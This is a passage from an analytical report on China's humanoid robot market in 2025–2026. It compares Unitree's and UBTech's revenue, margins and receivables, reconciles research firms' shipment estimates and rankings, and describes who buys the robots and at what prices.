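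Unitree must eventually pay those suppliers, whether or not the robots sell. It can easily afford to, since it held 7.354 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, most of it from the listing. But the cash flow is still a reason to doubt the quality of the growth.

### UBTech's revenue and losses

UBTech makes much more than humanoids. According to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), its revenue came from:

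| January–June, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size humanoids and related services | 38 | 590 |
| Small humanoids | 27 | 33 |
| Other robots, mainly for schools and logistics | 303 | 246 |
| Household devices such as cat litter boxes and lawnmowers | 252 | 259 |
| Garden machinery, car and hydraulic parts | 0 | 139 |
| Total, including minor sales | 621 | 1,269 |

UBTech's revenue rose 104.2%, and full-size humanoids supplied most of the increase. But the total includes 139 million yuan from garden machinery and parts sold by Fenglong Electric, a listed manufacturer that UBTech took control of in March 2026 and has included in its accounts since April. Without Fenglong, revenue from UBTech's existing business grew by about 82%, which is still very fast.

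UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids, which brought in an average of about 641,000 yuan each. Services can't have contributed much, because the whole group's service revenue was less than 8 million yuan. The average is about four times Unitree's revenue per humanoid in 2025, and about three times AgiBot's if AgiBot's 2 billion yuan all came from its own business. UBTech's robots are larger, and it sells many of them for industrial work.

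UBTech's average revenue per full-size humanoid has fallen, though. The company reported that the number it sold rose 1,946.7%, which means it sold 45 in the first half of 2025. Those brought in about 849,000 yuan each, so the average fell by about a quarter. Discounts may have little to do with this, because one or two unusual contracts could have raised the average for only 45 robots, and UBTech has since launched new models.

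Small humanoids bring in far less. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) puts UBTech's total humanoid sales at 16,123 units. Subtracting the 921 full-size machines leaves about 15,200 small ones, which brought in 33 million yuan, or a little over 2,000 yuan each.

UBTech's gross profit was 567 million yuan. It spent 303 million on research, 238 million on selling and 149 million on administration, which together exceeded gross profit by about 124 million. Expected bad debts added another 91 million to the loss, and tax added 59 million. UBTech can owe tax while losing money because some of its subsidiaries pay tax on their own profits.

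The loss of 339 million yuan was 23% smaller than a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) mistakenly reported it as 23% larger. The same article says Unitree's first-half net profit fell 19%, but that figure is for its recurring profit. Unitree went from a net loss of 32 million yuan to a net profit of 274 million.

Employee shares also affect UBTech's comparison. The company booked 72 million yuan of share-based pay in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Without it, the loss narrowed by only about 8%. Expected bad debts had the opposite effect, rising from 1 million yuan to 91 million, which UBTech says came mainly from a new way of estimating them. Without both items, the loss would have shrunk by about a third.

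The best argument that UBTech can become profitable is that its overheads are growing much more slowly than its sales. Research, selling and administration together cost slightly more than its entire revenue in the first half of 2025, but 54% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At its current gross margin, UBTech would need about 22% more revenue to cover those three costs if they stayed the same. But Yicai Global reports that UBTech expects to spend more than 700 million yuan on research in 2026, which implies that research spending will rise to about 400 million in the second half.

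### Is UBTech collecting what it is owed?

Customers owed UBTech 2.225 billion yuan at the end of June, far more than its revenue for the half-year. The company has counted 545 million of that as money it may never receive. About 768 million had been owed for more than a year.

Customers are slow to pay recent invoices too. At the end of 2025, UBTech had 891 million yuan of unpaid invoices less than six months old. Six months later, it had 500 million yuan of unpaid invoices between six months and a year old, which should mostly be the same ones. If so, customers had paid less than half of the 891 million. Some of the 500 million may have come with Fenglong, so the share paid could be somewhat higher.

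Unitree's customers owed it only 62 million yuan at the end of 2025, less than 4% of that year's revenue. Many of them are universities and technology companies that buy one or a few robots, and it also sells online. UBTech relies more on large projects, and a single customer supplied 24% of its half-year revenue. UBTech's revenue is therefore less certain to turn into cash than Unitree's, though this doesn't make its sales less real.

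UBTech's cash fell from 4.9 billion yuan to 2.4 billion in six months. It spent 1.67 billion of the difference on buying Fenglong. About two-thirds of the purchase price was goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the company's identifiable assets. If Fenglong performs worse than expected, UBTech will have to write off some of that goodwill, which will increase its reported loss however well its robot business does.

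### Why did one gross margin rise and the other fall?

UBTech's gross margin rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. The company attributes this mainly to selling more full-size humanoids, which have higher margins than its other products. Full-size humanoids went from 6% of revenue to 47%, so the overall margin would have risen even if no single product had become more profitable.

As a rough estimate, if UBTech's other products earned a gross margin of 35% in 2026, its humanoids must have earned about 56% for the company's total to reach 44.7%. If the other products earned less, as is quite possible for garden machinery parts, the humanoid margin was higher. It was probably close to or above Unitree's 54%, but it could still have fallen while UBTech's average rose.

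Unitree already sold almost only robots and their components, at a gross margin of about 60%, so it had no low-margin business comparable in size to UBTech's that could shrink as a share of sales and lift its average margin. When Unitree's average margin falls, the likely causes are lower prices, more expensive parts or a shift towards cheaper robots. The same conditions in the humanoid market could therefore produce opposite results at the two companies, and UBTech's margin is weak evidence that the market is getting more profitable.

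Dobot, a Shenzhen maker of robot arms that has moved into humanoids, increased its revenue by 106.6% while its gross margin barely changed, from 47.0% to 47.4%, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Yicai Global reports that its net loss widened by 164% to 108 million yuan, and growth in research spending accounts for most of the increase. The larger loss therefore looks like a choice to invest. But Dobot's embodied-AI business brought in only about 45 million of its 316 million yuan of revenue, so the steady margin mostly reflects ordinary robot arms.

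### Investment or competition?

Unitree's management attributes the fall in profit to spending on AI models, and there is good evidence that it is sincere. Wang said in August that AI models were the company's largest area of investment in both money and people (Yicai Global, *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*, 2026). The company allocated about 2 billion yuan from its listing to AI models, nearly 14 times its entire 2025 research budget.

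Unitree also had to catch up on research. Until 2025 it put most of its research into the robots' bodies and movement, and it acknowledges in the prospectus that it spent cautiously compared with some competitors. Even after it increased its research budget, it spent 263 million yuan in nine months, while UBTech spent 303 million in six. On this view, 2025 was unusual because Unitree was selling robots at high margins before it had begun to pay for the AI that would make them useful.

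Unitree's gross margin fell by about four percentage points in the second quarter of 2026 and another four in the third. Research spending doesn't explain this decline, because companies record it separately from the cost of making their products. Gross profit dropped by roughly 60 million yuan between the second and third quarters, so profit would have fallen even if research spending had stayed flat.

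Competition is the most obvious possible explanation. Unitree warned in the prospectus that weaker demand from robot rental businesses could set off price cuts and force it to lower its own prices. Hu (胡, 2026) points out in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that AgiBot overtook Unitree in humanoid shipments in the first half, that some robots have become cheaper, and that new companies are entering the market for four-legged robots. The tripling of selling costs is also consistent with competition, since a company with few competitors has less need to advertise.

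A lower margin doesn't prove there is a price war, because more expensive memory chips would reduce it even if robot prices stayed the same. So would strong sales of a cheap new model, which might be a sensible way to win customers.

At some point, investment also becomes a competitive necessity. If customers come to expect robots that can do useful work, and AgiBot and UBTech are spending heavily to provide them, Unitree has to spend as well. It could restore much of its profit for a year or two by cutting its research budget, but it might lose its position in the market. Such research is therefore a permanent cost of staying in business, even though management chose to take it on.

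In the nine-month figures, research was the largest single cause of the squeeze on profit, and its share was growing, but about two-thirds of the squeeze came from selling costs, administration and the lower gross margin. Investment therefore explains only part of the squeeze, and Unitree has an interest in stressing it.

Even optimistic analysts don't expect margins to return to 2025 levels soon. Zhang Yaqi reports that JPMorgan, which had just become much more positive about Unitree, forecasts 2028 revenue of 13.4 billion yuan and adjusted net profit of 3.2 billion yuan. That would be a margin of 24%, up from 19% in the first nine months of 2026 but well below the 35% in 2025.

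### What to look for in the next accounts

The latest results available in early December 2026 were Unitree's third-quarter report and UBTech's half-year results. UBTech must announce its 2026 results by the end of March 2027, and Unitree must publish its annual report by the end of April.

The most useful numbers in Unitree's report will be revenue, direct costs and robots sold for each product line, which give an average price and cost per robot. If prices have fallen faster than costs for similar models, competition is reducing the margin. If prices have held and costs have risen, expensive parts are the more likely cause. A change in the mix of models could distort the averages, so figures for humanoids as a whole may not be detailed enough.

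The notes to the accounts should also split inventory into parts and finished robots. A large stock of parts, along with rising advance payments from customers, would suggest that Unitree is preparing for orders. A large stock of finished robots, along with large write-downs, would suggest that it can't sell them at the prices it hoped for. Splitting research costs into computing, salaries and materials would help show how much of the research budget goes to AI.

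Unitree would need a recurring profit of about 242 million yuan in the fourth quarter to match its 2025 total of 591 million. It earned about 161 million in the same quarter of 2025 and hasn't earned more than about 204 million in any quarter of 2026, so its recurring profit for the year will probably fall. The fourth-quarter gross margin will be more informative than the profit figure. If the margin settles near 50% while research spending keeps rising, the investment explanation becomes more convincing, but another four-point drop would be hard to attribute to AI.

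The key figure for UBTech is how much of the 2.2 billion yuan its customers have paid. A separate gross margin for full-size humanoids would also show whether they are as profitable as the estimate of about 56% suggests.

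## How many humanoid robots are sold, and who sells the most?

Research firms' estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 to nearly 25,000. Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint and IDC all rank AgiBot first and Unitree second for that period. The three firms disagree about which of the two led in 2025, and UBTech says it outsold both in 2026.

### Estimates for the first half of 2026

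The table combines figures from Counterpoint Research (2026), Smart Analytics Global and IDC. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the Smart Analytics Global figures, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's. The row for other makers is the total minus AgiBot and Unitree.

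| January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide shipments | about 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 272% | nearly 300% | 432% |
| AgiBot | 8,400 (44%) | 9,700 (43%) | over 8,600 (35%) |
| Unitree | 5,900 (31%) | over 7,000 (31%) | about 5,000 (20%) |
| All other makers | about 4,800 | about 5,800 | about 11,000 |
| Share made by Chinese companies | over 97% | not given | 95% |
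| Share bought by Chinese customers | over 85% | not given | about 78% |

IDC has the highest total even though it counts fewer AgiBot and Unitree robots combined than either of the other two research firms. Its total is higher because it counts more robots from smaller makers, about twice as many as Counterpoint does. AgiBot's market share is lower in IDC's figures mostly because IDC estimates higher shipments for other makers.

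According to IDC, 78% of humanoid robots went to Chinese customers, while Smart Analytics Global puts that share at 85%. Smart Analytics Global's 97% figure is the share made by Chinese companies, on which the two firms almost agree. IDC's figures also imply that at least 4,000 Chinese-made humanoids went abroad, because foreign customers took about 5,400 robots and foreign companies made only about 1,200.

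Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives AgiBot more than 45% of the Chinese market, which looks wrong. That share would be at least 8,550 robots, out of the more than 8,600 AgiBot shipped worldwide. Almost none would be left for export, but AgiBot says overseas business makes up more than 30% of its total. The figure probably comes from dividing AgiBot's worldwide shipments by the Chinese total.

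The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group, gives a much higher estimate. It claims that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000 humanoids in the half-year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The article doesn't explain what the alliance counted.

### AgiBot's lead narrowed in the third quarter

Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives the market shares. The robot numbers below are those shares multiplied by 16,000, so they are slightly low.

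| July–September 2026 | Share | Approximate shipments |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 19.8% | 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | 850 |
| Galbot | 5.0% | 800 |

AgiBot's lead over Unitree fell from about 12 percentage points in the first half to less than three. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots than its first-half quarterly average of about 4,850, while Unitree shipped about 20% more than its own average.

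UBTech's figures changed the most. Counterpoint put its market share at 4.4% in the first half, or about 1,000 robots, so it shipped roughly three times as many in the next three months. The increase may be real, since UBTech launched three new models in June and planned to start delivering them in the second half. Counterpoint may also have begun to count more of UBTech's range. The company's annual results should help show which explanation is right.

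In August, Counterpoint forecast more than 50,000 shipments for 2026. That now looks cautious, because the industry could reach 50,000 even if shipments fell 25% in the fourth quarter. Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000, which would require about 41,000 in the second half, based on its own lower count for the first half.

### Who was first in 2025?

| 2025 | Worldwide total | AgiBot | Unitree | Ranked first |
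|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | AgiBot |
| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | not given | not given | AgiBot |
| IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | about 5,000 | AgiBot |
| Smart Analytics Global | not given | about 33% | 34% | Unitree |
| Unitree's own figure | – | – | over 5,500 | Unitree |

TechNode reports the Omdia figures. CGTN (2026) and *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) report the IDC figures. *智元机器人干翻宇树科技，拿下全球第一* (Liu 刘, 2026) reports the Smart Analytics Global ranking.

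The disagreement over who led in 2025 also affects how sources describe 2026. China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026) reported that AgiBot had overtaken Unitree for the first time, which is right if Unitree led in 2025. Counterpoint wrote that AgiBot "remained" the largest maker.

Smaller makers again account for much of the difference between the totals. Without AgiBot and Unitree, Omdia's total is about 3,600 robots and IDC's is about 7,800. For example, IDC put Leju Robotics at around 1,000, while Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), apparently using Omdia's report, put it between 150 and 500.

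Xinhua's count of 14,400 Chinese humanoids in 2025 is probably too low. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) gives that count as 80% of the world total, which implies a total of 18,000, the same as IDC's, and about 3,600 robots from outside China. The research firms' figures for foreign makers are all much lower. IDC's figures and ranges for individual Chinese makers add up to at least about 15,200. Xinhua may have mistaken the share of robots that stayed in China for the share made there.

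### Unitree's objection

Unitree responded to the early rankings on 22 January 2026, the day IDC released its report. It said that it had never disclosed its 2025 sales and that much of what was circulating online was wrong. It said it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers and produced more than 6,500. Those figures excluded its two-armed wheeled robots, and the company asked people not to combine different types of robot when comparing makers.

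The objection is reasonable, because a wheeled robot with two arms suits different work than a walking humanoid. It also benefits Unitree, which sells mostly two-legged humanoids, while AgiBot sells many robots on wheels.

Unitree's audited accounts largely support its figure. According to a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, cited by Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree's humanoid sales for 2025 came to 5,215 robots, and customers paid an average of roughly 166,400 yuan for each. Multiplying the two gives 868 million yuan, which matches the humanoid revenue in the accounts. Unitree may have delivered the other 300 or so robots in its figure but not yet been able to record them as sold.

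Unitree says in its prospectus that it ranked first in the world in humanoid shipments in 2025. Its audited figure is 47 robots higher than Omdia's count for AgiBot. The two companies' totals are nearly equal when wheeled models are included.

### Do robots on wheels count?

All three firms that published estimates for the first half of 2026 count wheeled humanoids. IDC treats them as a separate category of humanoid, Counterpoint includes AgiBot's wheeled G series, and so does Smart Analytics Global, according to Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*. Counting wheeled robots therefore doesn't explain why the three totals differ, but it greatly affects the ranking.

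AgiBot published a breakdown of its first 5,000 robots in December 2025. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* (2026) lists 1,742 from the full-size A series, 1,846 from the smaller X series and 1,412, or about 28%, from the wheeled G series. The next table recalculates each count, assuming the same share of AgiBot's shipments had wheels.

| Count | AgiBot, all humanoids | AgiBot, two-legged only (estimate) | Unitree |
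|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2025 | 5,168 | 3,700 | 4,200 |
| IDC, 2025 | 5,200 | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global, first half of 2026 | 8,400 | 6,000 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint, first half of 2026 | 9,700 | 7,000 | over 7,000 |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 8,600 | 6,200 | 5,000 |

Unitree would have led clearly in 2025 by any firm's figures. In the first half of 2026, Unitree and AgiBot would have been about level on two of the counts, and AgiBot would still have been ahead on IDC's.

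The estimate for 2025 is fairly reliable because most of those first 5,000 robots left the factory that year, but the estimate for 2026 is much weaker. Only about a fifth of AgiBot's first 10,000 robots were A-series models, so most of the second 5,000 must have come from other series. If those were mainly small two-legged X models, AgiBot also led in two-legged robots. If they were mainly G models, Unitree probably led in two-legged robots on at least two of the counts. Liu notes that Smart Analytics Global hasn't published the mix of robots in its count of 8,400.

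### UBTech's 16,123 humanoids

UBTech claims that it sold 16,123 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, all but 921 of them small, and that this made it the world's largest seller. The claim appears in *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal China.com that reads like a company announcement.

None of the three research firms can have counted UBTech's 15,200 or so small robots, because adding the company's total of 16,123 to the shipments of AgiBot and Unitree gives more than any of the firms' worldwide totals. Counterpoint's estimate of about 1,000 robots for UBTech is close to the company's figure for full-size robots.

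If Counterpoint had counted the small robots, its total would have risen to about 37,700. UBTech would have moved from fourth place to first, with 43% of the market, and AgiBot's share would have dropped from 43% to 26%.

Leaving out the small machines makes sense because they average little more than 2,000 yuan each and can't have much in common with a factory robot that costs hundreds of thousands. But any cut-off is partly arbitrary. AgiBot's X2 is only about 1.31 metres tall, according to Liu, and it counts as a humanoid in the rankings that AgiBot leads.

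The small robots might also explain the industry ministry's unusually high figure of more than 40,000 humanoids produced in the half-year. Based on IDC's figures, Chinese makers shipped about 23,500, and adding UBTech's small robots would bring the total to nearly 39,000. The two totals may be close by coincidence, though, since the ministry counted production and IDC counted shipments.

Even "full-size" has no agreed meaning. UBTech's definition requires a height of at least 1.6 metres and a main processor above a set computing power, and it excludes toys and remote-controlled machines. By that definition, UBTech claimed first place for 2025 with 1,079 robots, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). IDC sets the minimum height at 1.5 metres and ranked AgiBot first with 1,300, according to Zhang Yang's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*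 (2026). The height requirements can't fully explain the difference between the two rankings, because IDC credited UBTech with no more than 1,000 humanoids of any size that year.

### Produced, shipped or delivered?

Unitree produced more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, delivered more than 5,500 and recorded 5,215 as sold. Comparing its production with a competitor's sales would overstate Unitree's relative sales by about a quarter.

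According to Liu, Smart Analytics Global's count includes robots sent to dealers. A robot still in a dealer's warehouse wouldn't count as a delivery under Unitree's definition. When dealers are building up stock, shipments exceed customer purchases.

Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations in 2025 and forecast 50,000 shipments in 2026, an increase of 210%. It therefore appears to treat installations and shipments as the same thing, although "installations" sounds like a stricter measure.

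### Where do the research firms get their numbers?

Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that many of the estimates rest on what the makers report. Omdia's figures for 2025 are a likely example. Omdia put AgiBot's shipments at exactly 5,168, a count that would be hard to get without the company's help. For Unitree, which hadn't disclosed any sales, it gave a round 4,200, about 1,000 fewer than Unitree's audited accounts later showed.

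The estimates for the first half of 2026 also differ less for AgiBot than for Unitree. Counterpoint's figure for AgiBot is about 15% higher than Smart Analytics Global's, while its figure for Unitree is 40% higher than IDC's. The research firms seem to know more about AgiBot's shipments than Unitree's, perhaps because AgiBot tells them more.

This makes the rankings less independent than they look. If AgiBot gave similar numbers to several firms, the firms' agreement doesn't confirm that the numbers are right. Every maker also has a reason to publicise its own count, because a company that doesn't disclose one risks a low estimate.

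### Which conclusions hold on every count?

Even by the lowest estimate, humanoid robot shipments rose to 3.7 times their level a year earlier. Counterpoint and IDC both counted more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Chinese makers accounted for at least 95% of shipments in the first half.

AgiBot's first place in that half-year is fairly secure if the count includes wheeled robots and excludes UBTech's small ones. All three research firms count roughly this way, which is sensible for measuring the business as a whole. The size of AgiBot's lead is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 2,500 to 3,600 robots, and AgiBot's market share could be 35% or 44%.

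Unitree has a stronger claim than AgiBot to have sold the most two-legged humanoid robots in 2025. If wheeled robots are included, neither company has a convincing lead.

### Tesla, Figure and other makers outside China

The best-known American makers ship few humanoids. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Omdia's count, Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot shipped more than 5,000. Omdia's top six makers, listed in an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), are all Chinese. IDC's estimates are lower for some American companies, with Apptronik, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipping only tens of robots.

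Tesla is harder to rank because it builds robots for its own use. IDC described its humanoid as still in internal testing in 2025. Counterpoint ranked Tesla among the top five with nearly 5% of installations, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That share would be almost 800 robots. Counterpoint attributed it to increased production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid, so the count probably included robots that never left the company.

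These rankings give no exact 2026 figures for Tesla or Figure, but Counterpoint's top-five lists set an upper limit. Leju took fifth place in the first half with 650 robots, so neither American company can have shipped more than that. In the third quarter the limit was Galbot's total of about 800. Smart Analytics Global counted fewer than 600 humanoids shipped by all makers outside China in the first half, while IDC counted about 1,200. AgiBot alone shipped at least seven times as many on either count.

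The American companies Tesla and Figure shipped few robots, but Eurasia Magazine reports that both were in the top tier for product competitiveness in 2025, alongside AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech. Tesla's position could change quickly. Liu wrote in August that the company was due to begin mass production of Optimus in the third quarter, with the first robots going mainly to its own factories. Counts limited to outside sales would miss most of those robots.

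## Who buys the robots, and at what price?

Universities, entertainment and rental companies, and data-collection centres buy most humanoid robots. Factories are buying more than they did a year ago, but Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturing accounted for only 13% of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026. Prices start below 20,000 yuan for a small home robot and average more than 600,000 yuan for UBTech's full-size machines.

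### Three breakdowns of the customers

Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) breaks down the world's 2025 humanoid revenue by how the robots are used. Unitree's prospectus, as reported by Gasgoo, covers only Unitree's own humanoids. Lin and Wang cite a count of Chinese public tenders by the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, the industry group whose shipment estimate is well above the research firms'.

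| Breakdown | Coverage | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, 2025 | Estimated worldwide revenue, over $500 million | Entertainment 26%, data production 22%, manufacturing 17%, service and guidance 15%, logistics 6% |
| Unitree, January–September 2025 | One company's humanoid revenue | Research and education 73.6%, commercial 17.39%, industry 9.01% |
| The alliance, January–June 2026 | 218 Chinese tenders worth 1.723 billion yuan | Education and research 55.5%, industrial firms 21.1%, state bodies 20.6% |

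Counterpoint's shares add up to only 86%, and it doesn't explain the rest. They are also hard to reconcile with Unitree's figures. Unitree earned 868 million yuan, or about $120 million, from humanoids in 2025. If research and education made up 73.6% of that over the whole year, they brought in nearly $90 million, about 18% of Counterpoint's world total. Counterpoint attributes 22% to data production, a category it also calls "data production and research". That would leave only about 4% of the world total for data-collection centres and other makers' sales to universities. Some of Unitree's research customers must therefore fall under another heading or in the missing 14%.

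The alliance's percentages are probably shares of the number of tenders, although Lin and Wang don't say so. Counts of 121, 46 and 45 out of 218 tenders would give 55.5%, 21.1% and 20.6%. If the percentages are based on the number of tenders, they don't show who spent the most.

NetEase's (网易) *宇树IPO背后的302份招标书，关于人形机器人的六个真相* (2026) reviewed 749 Chinese procurement projects from early 2025 to June 2026 and found 302 that had bought humanoids, for a total of 1.838 billion yuan. Schools and universities placed 205 of the orders, about 68%, but state-owned companies spent 1.367 billion yuan, about 74% of the money. Two private companies spent another 7%. That leaves about 340 million yuan for schools, universities and government bodies together, so the average school or university order was at most about 1.7 million yuan.

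Both tender counts leave out exports, online orders and most private purchases. A few large projects can also distort them. June 2026 alone accounted for 896 million yuan, nearly half the total in NetEase's count, which covers about 17 months.

### Universities and schools

Universities mostly buy humanoids as teaching equipment and hardware for testing software. In its purchase specification for three robots, Tsinghua University asks for machines that students can program in Python and C++, enter in robot football and running competitions, and use for research on movement and perception.

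Software companies buy for similar reasons. Liu, Liu and Liu (刘, 刘 and 刘) asked sellers at the World Robot Conference in August who their customers were (*都是谁在买WRC上的机器人啊！*, 2026). A Unitree employee said some were companies that develop algorithms and need a capable robot to test them on.

These are real sales, and they spread Unitree's risk. Its five largest customers accounted for only 12.09% of revenue, according to Gasgoo. But a laboratory may need only a few robots, so growth depends on finding more laboratories or persuading existing ones to replace their machines.

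AgiBot is also supplying robots to universities, apparently at its own expense. Shanghai Observer's (上观新闻) *投入2亿元、超千台机器人，智元牵手20余所高校布局具身智能人才培养* (2026) reported in October that the company would put more than 1,000 robots into over 20 universities, including Peking and Tsinghua. AgiBot values the robots and software memberships at 200 million yuan. The article doesn't mention any payment by the universities. If they pay nothing, the robots could raise AgiBot's shipments without bringing in revenue. A thousand robots is about a tenth of what AgiBot says it shipped in the first half of the year.

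### Performance and rental companies

Today's humanoids can move well and attract a crowd, which is what performances require. Many of the buyers are rental companies, which Counterpoint says use AgiBot's small X2 widely in China.

AgiBot has an interest in the rental market itself. Lin and Wang list the rental platform Qingtian (擎天租) among the companies AgiBot has incubated, and Pandaily's *AgiBot CEO Deng Taihua* (2025) reported that Deng spoke at its launch in December 2025. Counterpoint describes an AgiBot-backed platform, apparently the same one, that offers robots from several makers and sends staff to support customers on site.

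Rents are lower for robots that stay in one place. A seller of human-looking guide robots told Liu and colleagues that restaurants and clothes shops pay about 10,000 yuan a month for one, or roughly 330 yuan a day. The robot stands at the door, greets people and poses for photographs. It costs 150,000 to 180,000 yuan, so an owner would have to rent it out for 15 to 18 months without a break to recover the purchase price, not counting transport and repairs.

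A robot hired for a single show should cost much more per day than a monthly rent divided by 30, because the fee has to cover delivery, an operator and the days between bookings.

Rental companies can also make demand look steadier than it is. They buy robots expecting to hire them out, so makers' sales can keep rising after the public has lost interest. Once rental companies have more robots than bookings, they can suddenly stop buying.

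### Data-collection centres

AI models for robots need recordings of physical tasks, and data-collection centres employ people to guide robots through the same movements repeatedly. China had more than 70 of these centres by the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned, according to TMTPost's *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (October 2026).

The centres matter most to the smaller makers. TMTPost reports that Leju earned 79.9 million yuan from data collection in 2025, which was 44.94% of the revenue from its Kuavo humanoids. Data collection overtook research and education that year as the robots' largest use. A Leju employee told Liu and colleagues that the company's largest order of 2025, worth 80 to 90 million yuan, came from a robot training site.

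Demand from these centres may not last. A centre in Beijing's Shougang Park, which opened in March 2025 with plans for 108 robots, closed within 18 months. One of the organisations behind it said the data wasn't good or precise enough. The site later reopened with a different technology. Some centres also have financial ties to the makers that supply them, so their orders are weaker evidence of demand.

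### Shops, tourist sites and public buildings

DexForce (跨维智能), whose humanoid works in a mock convenience store, told Liu and colleagues that it had sold a little over 30 of the robots since September 2025, some to shops at tourist sites and others to government data centres. Tourist sites are forgiving customers because visitors may still enjoy watching a robot that is slow to make popcorn or drops an ice cream.

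Public bodies and companies also buy robots to receive visitors and direct traffic. Noetix (松延动力) sold 100 to 200 of its upper-body robots in a year, mainly to museums, showrooms, airports and government service halls. Chinese cities use more than 30 robots from a company owned by the carmaker Chery to direct traffic, and hospitals in Wuhu use three others to guide patients.

One of Noetix's larger recent orders came from a steel company, which wanted the robots to show visitors around its factories' exhibition halls. This would count as an industrial sale in a breakdown by customer type, although the robots do no production work.

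A robot for shop work costs much more. Galaxea (星海图) quoted up to 1 million yuan for a retail robot, including the software and adaptation it needs. Its salesperson advised individuals not to buy one, because the robot can't yet run a convenience store by itself.

### Factories and power companies

Some factory orders are large. AgiBot has delivered robots under a contract worth more than 100 million yuan with the car-parts maker Joyson Electronics, according to Fan (*China's AgiBot expands overseas after topping global humanoid robot shipments*). Galbot has an order from Baida Precision (百达精工) for more than 1,000 robots, according to Xu (许, 2026, *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下*). Counterpoint says UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000.

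Humanoids compete with cheaper machines that already work well, and a factory has little reason to buy a humanoid for a job that a fixed robot arm can do. Rokae (珞石), which makes robot arms, told Liu and colleagues that it sold about 15,000 arms in 2025 and another 15,000 in the first half of 2026, for 50,000 to 500,000 yuan each. Counterpoint's 13% for manufacturing comes to about 2,900 humanoids worldwide in the same six months.

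Power companies have a better reason, because inspections and repairs often take place where a fixed machine is no use. According to Xu, State Grid planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan. That is almost four times the value of all 218 tenders in the alliance's half-year count. But not all of these robots are humanoids, so the plan isn't a forecast of humanoid sales.

### Households

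Few families have a humanoid robot. One company claims to have placed its household robot in 500 homes, and a demonstration model opened drinks and folded clothes at the August conference. The robot rents for 3,000 yuan a month and was due to go on sale at the end of the year for 30,000 to 40,000 yuan. An employee told Liu and colleagues that the company lost money on rentals because it had to pay for shipping and engineers' visits.

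Swancor's Q1 is a simpler and much cheaper product. It weighs 15 kilograms and folds to fit in a backpack. Lin and Wang describe owners 3D-printing new shells for it, so many buyers may treat it as a hobby or companion robot and not expect it to do housework. Swancor's large advance payments suggest strong interest, but some of that money may have come from dealers.

### Has demand moved beyond demonstrations?

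AgiBot's senior vice-president Yao Maoqing said in July that embodied AI would move from testing to large-scale commercial use this year, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 give his prediction some support.

| Use, January–June 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number of robots |
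|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | above 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Counterpoint says manufacturing's and logistics' shares of shipments rose while total shipments nearly quadrupled, so the number of robots going to factories and warehouses must have grown faster than the total. These shares can't be compared with Counterpoint's 17% and 6% for 2025, which are shares of revenue. Industrial robots tend to cost more, so their share of revenue is normally larger than their share of shipments.

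TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a much more optimistic split, with industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. Both splits could be right if "commercial" includes paid performances and rentals, but the 70% figure would then be weak evidence that customers have moved beyond demonstrations.

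Other estimates support the sceptics. IDC (2026) wrote in April that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. A Chinese government research institute cited by NetEase found that only 4% of the humanoids sold in China worked directly in industry, logistics or similar high-value jobs.

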